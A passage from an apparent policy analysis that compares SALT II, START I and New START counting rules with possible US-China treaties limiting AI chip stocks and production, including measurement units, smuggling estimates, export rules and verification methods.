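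Each choice of measure also favoured one side. Equal launcher totals suited Washington's existing plans, while equal throw-weight at the American level would have required the Soviet Union to give up its best missiles. Moscow rejected equal throw-weight for MIRVed missiles in the summer of 1974, and the Vladivostok terms did not limit throw-weight. Schlesinger accepted them anyway, arguing that the United States could build larger missiles if it needed to. His position was not always consistent. He once dismissed an extra 300 Soviet MIRVed missiles as strategically meaningless, and Ford replied that he would be happy to argue that if he were the one with the extra 300.

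### Simple equality against a fair exchange

The case for equal totals is largely that they are easy to understand. A senator, or a rival government deciding whether it has been cheated, can see that both sides have the same limit of 2,400 without working out how many bombers make up for a submarine. But an equal total can hide a large difference in strength, as the throw-weight dispute showed, and it gives each side a reason to compete in whatever the total leaves out. It may also encourage a government to build weapons it had not planned, in order to reach its limit.

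Offsets let states keep forces that suit their geography and industry. Even Schlesinger thought in 1974 that American technology had balanced the larger Soviet numbers in 1972. But nobody could show that a given lead in MIRVs was worth the actual gap of 648 launchers rather than 300 or 1,000. A rival can also erode the offset by copying the technology while a treaty keeps its lead in launchers fixed.

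Leaving half of the offset out of the 1972 agreement was a bigger problem than using an offset. Washington could have accepted fewer launchers in return for a fixed advantage in MIRVed missiles. Nixon tried this in June 1974, proposing 1,100 MIRVed launchers for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union, but Moscow had tested its own MIRVs by then and refused.

### Chips against electricity and factories

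The United States and China also have different strengths in AI. The tenfold American lead in computing is probably between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, against about 4,400 in the United States, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. It also leads in adopting automation. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States, a ratio of 8.7 to 1.

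This difference is partly deliberate. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers as running several AI races at once, with more emphasis on efficient models, adoption and AI in the physical world. He attributed this partly to China's limited access to computing and capital.

An equal ceiling on chips would be simple, but one set at China's level would require the United States to give up most of its chips. If the ceiling were set at the American level, much as the Vladivostok ceiling was set above American plans, China would be allowed to increase its stock tenfold, which American export controls exist to prevent. An offset would avoid both problems by letting the United States keep more chips and crediting China for its other strengths.

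Negotiators could try to write that offset as a formula, multiplying a state's chips by a factor for electricity, a factor for robots, or both. The two totals would be equal only if China's other advantages were worth a factor of ten. The table shows the claims both governments would then have to accept.

| What offsets the American 10-to-1 lead in chips | Chinese advantage | What the offset would have to assert |
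|---|---|---|
| Electricity alone | 2.3 to 1 | Doubling a state's electricity adds as much AI strength as having 6.8 times the chips |
| Robot installations alone | 8.7 to 1 | Doubling robot installations adds as much as having 2.1 times the chips |
| Both, with equal weight | 2.3 to 1 and 8.7 to 1 | Doubling either one adds as much as having 1.7 times the chips |

(For electricity alone, 2.3 must be raised to the power 2.76 to reach 10, and 2 raised to the same power is 6.8.)

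The claim about electricity is very hard to defend at present, because electricity is useful for AI only when there are chips to run on it. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. A million of them running all year would use about 12 terawatt-hours, or 0.1 per cent of China's generation, and more power stations would not make those chips do more work. Cheap power does help China run less efficient domestic chips, and it would matter much more if China could obtain ten or twenty times as many chips. China could therefore fairly ask for credit for its potential, but the United States would have a fair objection that most of that potential is unused.

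Robot installations look like a better match in the table only because the ratio is larger. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements and use no modern AI. The number of robots partly indicates manufacturing strength, which may be what a state ultimately wants from AI, but installing more of them does not reduce the threat from a rival's chips.

If a treaty fixed the American lead in chips but only assumed that China would keep its lead in electricity, China would be in the position the United States was in after 1972. It would have accepted fewer chips in exchange for an advantage that the United States remained free to erode by building power stations.

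### Ratios proposed in Washington

American officials and commentators have begun to state ratios for computing, but as export rules rather than offers to China. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers. AI Frontiers calculated that this could permit up to two million sales, and proposed instead that Washington manage exports to keep an overall lead of about 8 or 9 to 1.

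A ratio of chip sales is very different from a ratio of chips owned. Suppose the United States owned ten million H100-equivalents and China owned one million. If China bought two million H200s, which perform arithmetic at about the same speed as H100s, it would have three million, and the American lead would fall from 10:1 to 3.3:1 until American buyers added more.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter rule. As AI Frontiers describes it, Washington would approve chip exports only while total American computing power in AI data centres was at least ten times China's. Jackson had asked only that the United States not accept less than the Soviet Union, whereas Moolenaar's rule would require a tenfold lead and give China no offsetting advantage.

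Several analysts doubt that any bargain of this kind is worth pursuing. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) thinks applying limits designed for weapons to a general-purpose technology is a mistake. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official dialogue to stay a modest exchange of technical practices and to exclude export controls. That would make the talks easier to hold, but it would also remove the most obvious concession the United States could offer, since advanced chips are what China most lacks.

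## Launcher and warhead counting rules from SALT II to New START

At Vladivostok, Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each side could have up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, but neither government could see how many warheads the other's missiles carried. Satellites could photograph silos, submarines in port and bombers on runways, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone inside a closed silo. Over the next thirty-six years, negotiators wrote three sets of rules for counting weapons from what they could see.

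Even whole missiles were hard to count. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, an article opposing the treaty, explains that satellites couldn't see through factory roofs, that the Soviet Union often moved finished missiles at night and in random batches, and that clouds often hid its four main missile plants. American intelligence counted silos instead.

The obvious objection to counting launchers was that a silo can be reloaded and fired again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* describes a Soviet exercise in reloading silos for the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, in which crews moved real hardware. A limit on launchers would not have stopped Moscow from stockpiling spare missiles. The negotiators therefore banned rapid-reload systems and prohibited storing surplus missiles at launch sites, but spare missiles elsewhere remained hard to find.

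### The type rule in SALT II

Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter, Ford's successor, signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. The US Senate never voted on the treaty, but both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. SALT II kept the equal ceilings of Vladivostok and added smaller limits within them. The limit of 1,320 now covered bombers with long-range cruise missiles as well as MIRVed missiles. Within that total, each side could have no more than 1,200 MIRVed missiles, of which no more than 820 could be land-based.

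To apply these limits, each side had to know which of the other's missiles had MIRVs. The negotiators relied on flight tests, because a missile that flies thousands of kilometres and releases its warheads in space is difficult to hide from a rival's radars. The text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets out a type rule in two steps:

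1. If a type of missile has ever flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counts as MIRVed.
2. If a launcher has been developed and tested for such a missile, or has ever contained or launched one, every launcher of that type counts as a MIRV launcher, apart from those used for tests and training.

The Soviet Union had tested three types of land-based missile with both single and multiple warheads. Under SALT II's counting rule, every missile of those types counted as MIRVed, regardless of how many warheads it carried.

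SALT II limited how many warheads each missile could carry, but not the total number of warheads. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than that type had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. Each side could introduce one new type, with at most ten warheads, and submarine missiles could carry at most fourteen. Each launcher still counted as one, but both governments knew the maximum number of warheads it was supposed to hold.

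### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule caused a problem at two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine. Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1976) that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind that American analysts associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. Intelligence suggested that some held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but there was no hard evidence of how many. Soviet negotiators asked for special treatment, saying that most of the launchers held the SS-11.

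If that was true, counting every launcher as MIRVed would overstate the number of MIRVed launchers in the two fields by at least 91. Exempting the fields would have been worse for Washington, because Soviet crews could have replaced the old missiles with new ones without any change visible to satellites.

Carter asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to count all 180 launchers. According to the Office of the Historian's record of their meeting in September 1977, Gromyko called the question "artificially contrived" and insisted that the two kinds of launcher had visible differences that allowed American satellites to tell them apart. But he agreed to count all 180 towards the limit of 820, which would use up more than a fifth of it. He linked the decision to Carter's assurance that Moscow could put MIRVs on as many of its 308 heavy missiles as it liked.

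The final SALT II treaty settled a dispute over the missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk by counting every launcher there as a launcher of multiple-warhead (MIRV) missiles. To prevent another dispute, it also required any future MIRV silo to look different from a silo for single-warhead missiles.

Any rule based on tests still had a weakness. Carter pointed out at the same meeting that a state could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with a MIRV system already proven on another missile. Gromyko thought American technicians could surely tell what they were watching, and asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" But Carter was worried about changes engineers might make after the test, which no radar could detect.

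### Telling one bomber from another

Aircraft were a different problem because air forces often use one airframe for several jobs. The Soviet Myasishchev, which NATO called the Bison, served as both a heavy bomber and a tanker. A rule that counted every aircraft of that type as a bomber would have included the tankers, but exempting them would have meant trusting Moscow to say which aircraft were tankers.

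SALT II used "functionally related observable differences", which are features, visible by satellite, that show an aircraft can't do a particular job. A lack of bomb-bay doors on a tanker would qualify, but the word "tanker" painted on its wing would not, because the aircraft could still drop bombs. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers suitable differences within six months of the treaty taking effect.

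The standard was looser for distinguishing existing heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without them. Any externally visible difference was enough, even one unrelated to the weapons. The US Air Force added small curved fairings where the wings of its cruise-missile B-52s met the fuselage, so that Soviet analysts could identify them in photographs. An unmarked B-52 seen with cruise missiles would then be evidence of a violation, although the fairings did not show what the unmarked B-52s could carry.

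The negotiators ruled on some aircraft by name. They classed the Tupolev-142, a relative of the Tupolev-95 bomber, as a separate type in its existing anti-submarine form. They argued longer over the Soviet Backfire bomber and left it out of the totals.

### Fixed warhead numbers in START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two states signed in July 1991, was the first of these agreements to limit warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an official American commentary, gives the final limits for each side as 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on missiles. The treaty also limited throw-weight, the measure Schlesinger had cared about, to 3,600 tonnes, which was about 54 per cent of the Soviet total and well above the American one.

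A "warhead" in START I is "not a physical object, but a unit of account", according to the commentary. The treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so a Soviet SS-18 counted as ten whether it carried ten or six. An empty silo counted as if it held a missile, because otherwise a state could have removed its missiles before a count and put them back afterwards.

New missiles needed a formula. The starting point was again the largest number of warheads seen in a flight test, and this now included rehearsals, in which a missile went through the motions of releasing a warhead without letting one go. To prevent the trick that had worried Carter, the negotiators added a minimum:

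minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down

Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and its lightest warhead weighs 100 kilograms. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, the weight of 4.4 such warheads, so the missile would count as carrying at least four even if it had flown with only one. Modern missiles used roughly half of their throw-weight for warheads, and a figure of 50 per cent would have given five. The Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 per cent because some of their designs were less efficient and they did not want the count to include warheads the missiles could not lift. Each side could work out how the percentage would affect its own forces, as with the weights in the naval yardstick of 1929.

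A state could also lower the number of warheads counted for an existing missile by removing some of them, which was called downloading. The negotiators restricted this because crews could put the warheads back. Each side could claim credit for removing at most 1,250 warheads. Land-based missiles of the same type but with different counts could not share a base, so if an inspector found three warheads on a missile at a base declared to have only single-warhead missiles, that would be a violation.

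### The bomber discount

The fixed warhead counts for missiles usually equalled or exceeded the number actually carried, while those for bombers were deliberately too low. The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each but could carry up to 20. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each but could carry up to 16. A bomber with only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried.

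Suppose the United States had 150 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each, and another 100 with 16 bombs or short-range missiles each:

| Bombers | Could carry | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 150 with long-range cruise missiles | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 100 with bombs or short-range missiles | 1,600 | 100 |
| Whole force | 4,600 | 1,600 |

The total counted is about 35 per cent of what the bombers can carry. If the United States also had 4,400 warheads on missiles, it would reach the limit of 6,000 but could deliver 9,000.

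Washington wanted the discount partly because it had far more bombers, but it also had a good argument that bombers are less suited to a surprise attack. A missile reaches its target in about half an hour and nobody can call it back, whereas a bomber takes many hours, its crew can turn round, and it may have to get past air defences, which START I did not limit. If a bomb had counted the same as a missile warhead, each side would have had a reason to replace bombers with missiles.

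Moscow was less keen, because it thought the rule undercounted American cruise missiles. It accepted the discount in return for limits on its use and a similar discount for Soviet bombers. American bombers beyond the first 150 would count at the full number of cruise missiles they were equipped to carry, and no bomber could have more than 20. The discounts could leave up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons on cruise-missile bombers uncounted. The Soviet figure partly allowed for future bombers, since the Soviet Union had fewer than 180 heavy bombers of all kinds in 1990.

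The discount also avoided a verification problem. Air forces can keep a bomber's weapons in a bunker and load them shortly before take-off, so an inspector who looks inside a parked bomber learns very little about what it would carry in a war.

### Declared warheads in New START

In the next treaty, signed in 2002, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to reduce their forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each by the end of 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia had wanted definitions and counting rules like those of START I, but the treaty contained none, so each government decided for itself what to count.

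New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, brought counting rules back. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) lists the limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. For missiles, the negotiators replaced fixed warhead numbers with a count of the warheads actually on board. They also stopped assuming that an empty launcher contained a missile, as the State Department fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains. An empty silo counted towards the 800 but added no warheads.

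This was possible because inspectors by then had fifteen years of practice under START I. Each state declared its warheads, and inspectors arriving at a missile base received a list of how many each missile there carried. They picked one missile, the hosts opened it with the warheads covered to protect their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

Ten such visits a year could not check every missile, but they made cheating risky. If a state had hidden extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, one random pick would have a 20 per cent chance of landing on one of those missiles. Ten independent picks would have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of doing so at least once.

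For bombers the count became less accurate. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as a single warhead, even one built to carry 20. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime, so counting what was on board would have given zero, and counting what they could carry would have reopened the old argument. The three treaties therefore gave very different figures for the same American weapons:

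| | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Minuteman III silo | 1 MIRV launcher | 3 warheads | No warheads |
| Minuteman III with one warhead | 1 MIRV launcher | 3 warheads, unless downloaded | 1 warhead |
| B-52 equipped for 20 cruise missiles | 1 bomber, within the 1,320 | 10 warheads, if among the first 150 | 1 warhead |

Critics in Washington focused on the bombers. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* cited a Russian news agency report that Russia could keep 2,100 warheads under a limit of 1,550. That figure is plausible, because 61 bombers, each carrying ten weapons but counted as one, would account for the difference. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that the treaty might not require any real reduction in deployed warheads.

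These critics were right that 1,550 was not the true number. But both countries could use the discount, and each knew how many bombers the other had. The discount was a bigger problem for anyone who quoted 1,550 as a measure of nuclear strength.

### What the rules encouraged states to build

Each rule gave up some accuracy for a total that both sides would accept, and replaced an undetectable violation with a detectable one. Under SALT II, satellites could not detect a Soviet crew putting extra warheads on a missile, but American radars could detect a missile test with too many. A treaty on AI chips could make the same trade by rating every chip of a given model at the same speed, however its owner uses it.

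The counting rules also gave states reasons to arm, test or dismantle weapons differently. Under SALT II, a MIRV silo counted the same even if it held a single-warhead missile, so a state had reason to deploy a missile with a full load of warheads. START I counted empty silos against its limits, which gave states a reason to demolish them. It also counted each of the US Air Force's new B-2 bombers as one warhead, although a B-2 could carry sixteen bombs, as long as the B-2 had not been tested with long-range nuclear cruise missiles. This gave the Air Force a reason not to run such a test.

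New START favored keeping missiles that had room for more warheads than they carried. The United States put one warhead on each Minuteman III, kept the missiles, and stored many of the warheads it had removed. This was legal, and it made the count of deployed warheads accurate. But the United States could also add hundreds of warheads to its missiles if the treaty ended, and START I's rules on downloading were meant to limit that possibility.

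### After the expiry of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but its verification had stopped well before that. Moscow suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia refused both inspections and the required data exchanges from 2023. Both governments said they were still keeping to the treaty's limits, and Washington never accused Moscow of exceeding them.

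No treaty has replaced New START. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its limits for another year, and Trump called this a "good idea", but according to a Putin aide the United States never formally replied. Lewis and Stein (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026) that no dialogue was taking place.

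Putin joined Trump and Xi at the Shenzhen summit in November, where the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, much as they did in 1979. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told ABC News that American intelligence could detect Russian violations on its own. Her claim is more convincing for new silos or submarines than for extra warheads on existing missiles, since only the warhead count needed inspectors.

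Washington wants any new treaty to include China, which reopens the question of what to make equal. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A common limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China more than double its arsenal. A freeze would keep China at about an eighth of the American total. In February, China's foreign ministry said that asking the country to join disarmament talks at this stage was neither fair nor reasonable.

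## AI chip stocks and chip production capacity

AI chips are the closest thing in AI to battleships or missile silos, because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. A treaty could limit either the number of chips a state owns or the number it can make each year. On current estimates, the American lead over China is at least twice as large in annual production capacity as in chips owned.

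### What one chip counts for

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the conversion used by Epoch, a research institute that tracks computing power. It takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, according to its maker, and divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion. (An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second.)

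American export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, but multiplying by 16 instead of 8 gives the same score. An exporter therefore can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at another precision.

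Both units measure only arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same H100 conversion as Epoch but warns against relying on it alone. The conversion leaves out memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory. McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, notes that bandwidth often matters more than processing speed for running finished models. The network matters too, because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, and a chip with a slow connection spends much of its time waiting.

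Software also affects how close a chip comes to its rated speed. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about 76 per cent of the H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers got only about 60 per cent of the H100's performance from it, according to McGuire.

Suppose State A owns 900,000 Nvidia H200s and 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, while State B owns 200,000 H200s and 1.1 million 910Cs. An H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, the same as an H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. A 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 and a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second.

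| Unit | State A | State B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 | B, by 30% |
| H100-equivalents on paper (TPP gives the same ratio) | 976,000 | 1,036,000 | B, by 6% |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4.64 million | 4.48 million | A, by 4% |
| H100-equivalents, with the 910C at 60% | 960,000 | 860,000 | A, by 12% |
| H100-equivalents for 8-bit floating-point work | 938,000 | 618,000 | A, by 52% |

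The last row covers work in a number format that the 910C doesn't support directly, so the chip has to do that work at 16 bits and reaches about 38 per cent of the H200's speed.

Each state would want the unit that made it look weaker, as with the naval yardstick of 1929. State B would choose the last row, and State A would choose a plain count of chips. Measured performance is probably the fairest unit, but it changes whenever engineers improve the software, and the two sides would have to agree on a test. Rated speed is cruder, but it works as a type rule because both governments can look up the chip model and get the same number.

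The treaty would also need a lower limit, and buyers would seek chips just below it. Chinese firms have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards this year to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research on careers and global risks. The cards fall just under the limits in the American export rules.

### Why estimates of the American lead differ

Published estimates of the American lead in AI computing range from about 9 to 1 to about 16 to 1. AI Frontiers estimated in April 2026 that the lead was between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, comparing each country's stock of chips weighted by how effective each chip is. 80,000 Hours gave a figure of roughly 16 to 1 in late 2026, without showing how it was derived.

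Some narrower counts give the United States a smaller lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production data, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the two countries 75 and 15 per cent, or 5 to 1, but only for the supercomputers in its dataset. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch's data on verified systems, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of China's computing is hard to see.

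Smuggling is probably the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. The first added up the chips reported as diverted in indictments and news stories, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

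The same report implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and that the world had about 22 million. Roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which would be about 16.5 million. Changing only the estimate of smuggling then gives very different ratios:

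| Smuggled to China by end of 2025 | China's total | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 14 to 1 |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 11 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 9 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 6 to 1 |

These are rough figures, but they show that two careful analysts could disagree by a factor of two without disputing a single official record.

Epoch's figure for deliveries since 2022 includes chips that have since failed or gone out of use. Removing them would probably increase the American lead, because China's stock is likely to be older, as export controls have kept it from buying as many new chips. Rated speed may also overstate the strength of Chinese stocks. In early 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power by rated speed, but cautioned that real performance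 might differ.

Chips must also be counted either by owner or by location, which determines whether a cluster that an American company runs in Norway counts as American or Norwegian. According to Epoch AI, five American companies alone owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so the American share is larger by owner. Both methods leave out of China's total the foreign chips that Chinese firms rent, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, though Gavekal Technologies reports new American restrictions on such remote access.

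The 12 to 1 and 16 to 1 ratios may differ partly because they describe different dates. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and American buyers have taken most of it.

### Equal stocks and unequal factories

Suppose two states each own 10 million H100-equivalents, but one makes 4 million a year and the other makes 1 million. If both keep everything they make, the ratio after t years is:

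(10 + 4t) ÷ (10 + t)

After one year the ratio is 14 to 11, a lead of 27 per cent. The table shows how soon the faster producer would pass various limits if output stayed constant, and if both states' output grew 2.5-fold a year, as world sales have recently.

| Lead of the faster producer | Constant output | Growing output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 months | Under 4 months |
| 25% | 11 months | 8 months |
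| 100% | 5 years | 23 months |

A treaty that only recorded equal chip stocks on the day of signing would be out of date before most new data centres were finished. A permanent cap on stocks would prevent this while both states obeyed it. But the state with larger chip factories could keep them running by selling chips abroad, and it would pull ahead quickly if the treaty ended.

A limit on production would deal with that problem. Negotiators could apply it to finished chips or to the inputs that factories need. Epoch AI tracks three of these inputs: logic wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory prints processors; packaging wafers, which join the processors to their memory; and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the very fast memory beside the processor.

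AI chip production depends on a few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three firms make HBM, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. New factories take years to build, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), so a rival would have some warning of an expansion.

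Counting inputs can mislead because output depends on whichever input is scarcest. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by McGuire, estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for about 750,000 of its two-die chips, but expected it to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it lacked HBM. A count of wafers would therefore have made Huawei's output look at least two and a half times as large as SemiAnalysis expected. A count of Chinese-made memory would understate output, because only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year contain it, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest rely on stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower substitutes.

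### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and every recent estimate puts its output at a few per cent of Nvidia's. McGuire estimated the computing power each company would produce by multiplying the rated speed of its chips by the number it was likely to make. He assumed that Huawei would make a million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 6.75 million, which put Huawei's total at under 3 per cent of Nvidia's. Doubling Huawei's assumed chip count raised the figure to about 4 per cent. In both cases the percentage falls in later years because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

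Epoch's September 2026 estimate is similar, putting Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) cites a lower figure from the Institute for Progress. It expected the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or between 0.9 and 2.3 per cent of the American total. This figure is lower partly because it compares Huawei with all American production, not just Nvidia's. McGuire calculated that Google's own chips added about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025.

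These shares imply an American lead in production of at least 25 to 1, and 80,000 Hours puts it at about 50 to 1 for the two countries as a whole. The gap in stocks is smaller because China has bought or smuggled many chips that it could not make. Washington would therefore find a treaty requiring equal production even harder to accept than one requiring equal stocks.

All these estimates also credit American companies with chips that TSMC makes mostly in Taiwan. If a treaty counted production where it happens, Taiwan would have by far the largest total and the United States a small one. Negotiators could assign each chip to the country of its designer, but then a Chinese designer's chips would count as Chinese even if an American company bought them. If they assigned chips to the buyer's country, they would be measuring additions to each country's stock rather than production.

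### The H200 rule of January 2026

American regulations already contain one ratio of AI chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, began deciding case by case whether to license sales of certain chips to China and Macau, instead of presuming that it would refuse. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls under both limits.

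The text states the cap, half of American sales, in two ways. Its introduction compares shipments of a product to China and Macau with shipments of that product to customers in the United States. The clause that applicants must certify instead compares the total TPP exported with the total TPP shipped to American customers since the product first went on sale. For a single model such as the H200, the two versions give the same limit because every unit has the same TPP.

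The cap applies to each product separately. Suppose American customers have bought 4 million H200s and 6 million newer chips. China could then buy 2 million H200s, which is half the American total for that model but a fifth of all the chips Americans have bought, and less than a fifth when measured by speed. If BIS approved a second model, China could buy half as many of that one too. AI Frontiers warns that applying the same percentage to more powerful chips would narrow the American lead further.

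The exporter supplies the sales figures, and BIS confirms them by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. This is much easier than verifying a treaty, because BIS can demand records from the seller and doesn't have to find the chips already in China. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' speed and bandwidth. To qualify, chips must ship directly from the United States. BIS will still normally refuse requests to re-export them or transfer them within China (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026).

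Washington's rule offered China a more generous ratio than the existing one, but it had little effect in its first months. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, but China had received none by April, according to Feith. To protect domestic chipmakers, Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off, 80,000 Hours reports. Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China before it reportedly switched the production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips for American customers, according to the Institute for Progress.

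### Finding and checking the chips

To verify a limit on stocks, each state would declare its chips, and the other would check that the declared chips were where they should be and that no others existed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close the main tools are to use. Its "near term" rating means a tool needs engineering work but no new research.

| Tool | What it can check | Readiness |
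|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Now |
| Analysis of trade records | Whether shipments match declarations | Now |
| Register of individual chips | Who should have each chip | Near term |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near term |
| Tamper-resistant location hardware | The same, against a determined state | Needs research |

A register would give every chip an identity at the factory and record each later sale or move. The identity would have to be inside the chip, because a label is easy to change. In one case described by 80,000 Hours, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. A register is practical mainly because so few factories make advanced chips. Registering the millions of chips already in use would be much harder, because their owners would have to declare them.

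The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. A signal can't travel more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal from a server in Singapore gets to a chip and back within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is more than four times that distance from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years. The check works only for chips that are switched on, connected and already on the register.

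Inspections can show that chips are missing from a declared site. According to reporting cited in Epoch AI's study of smuggling, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China. Trade records can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

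Component records could provide another check on the factories. If a chip needs eight stacks of HBM, a state that has obtained 8 million stacks can't have made more than a million of those chips. Inspectors would need access to Chinese memory makers and chip factories as well as to TSMC and its suppliers.

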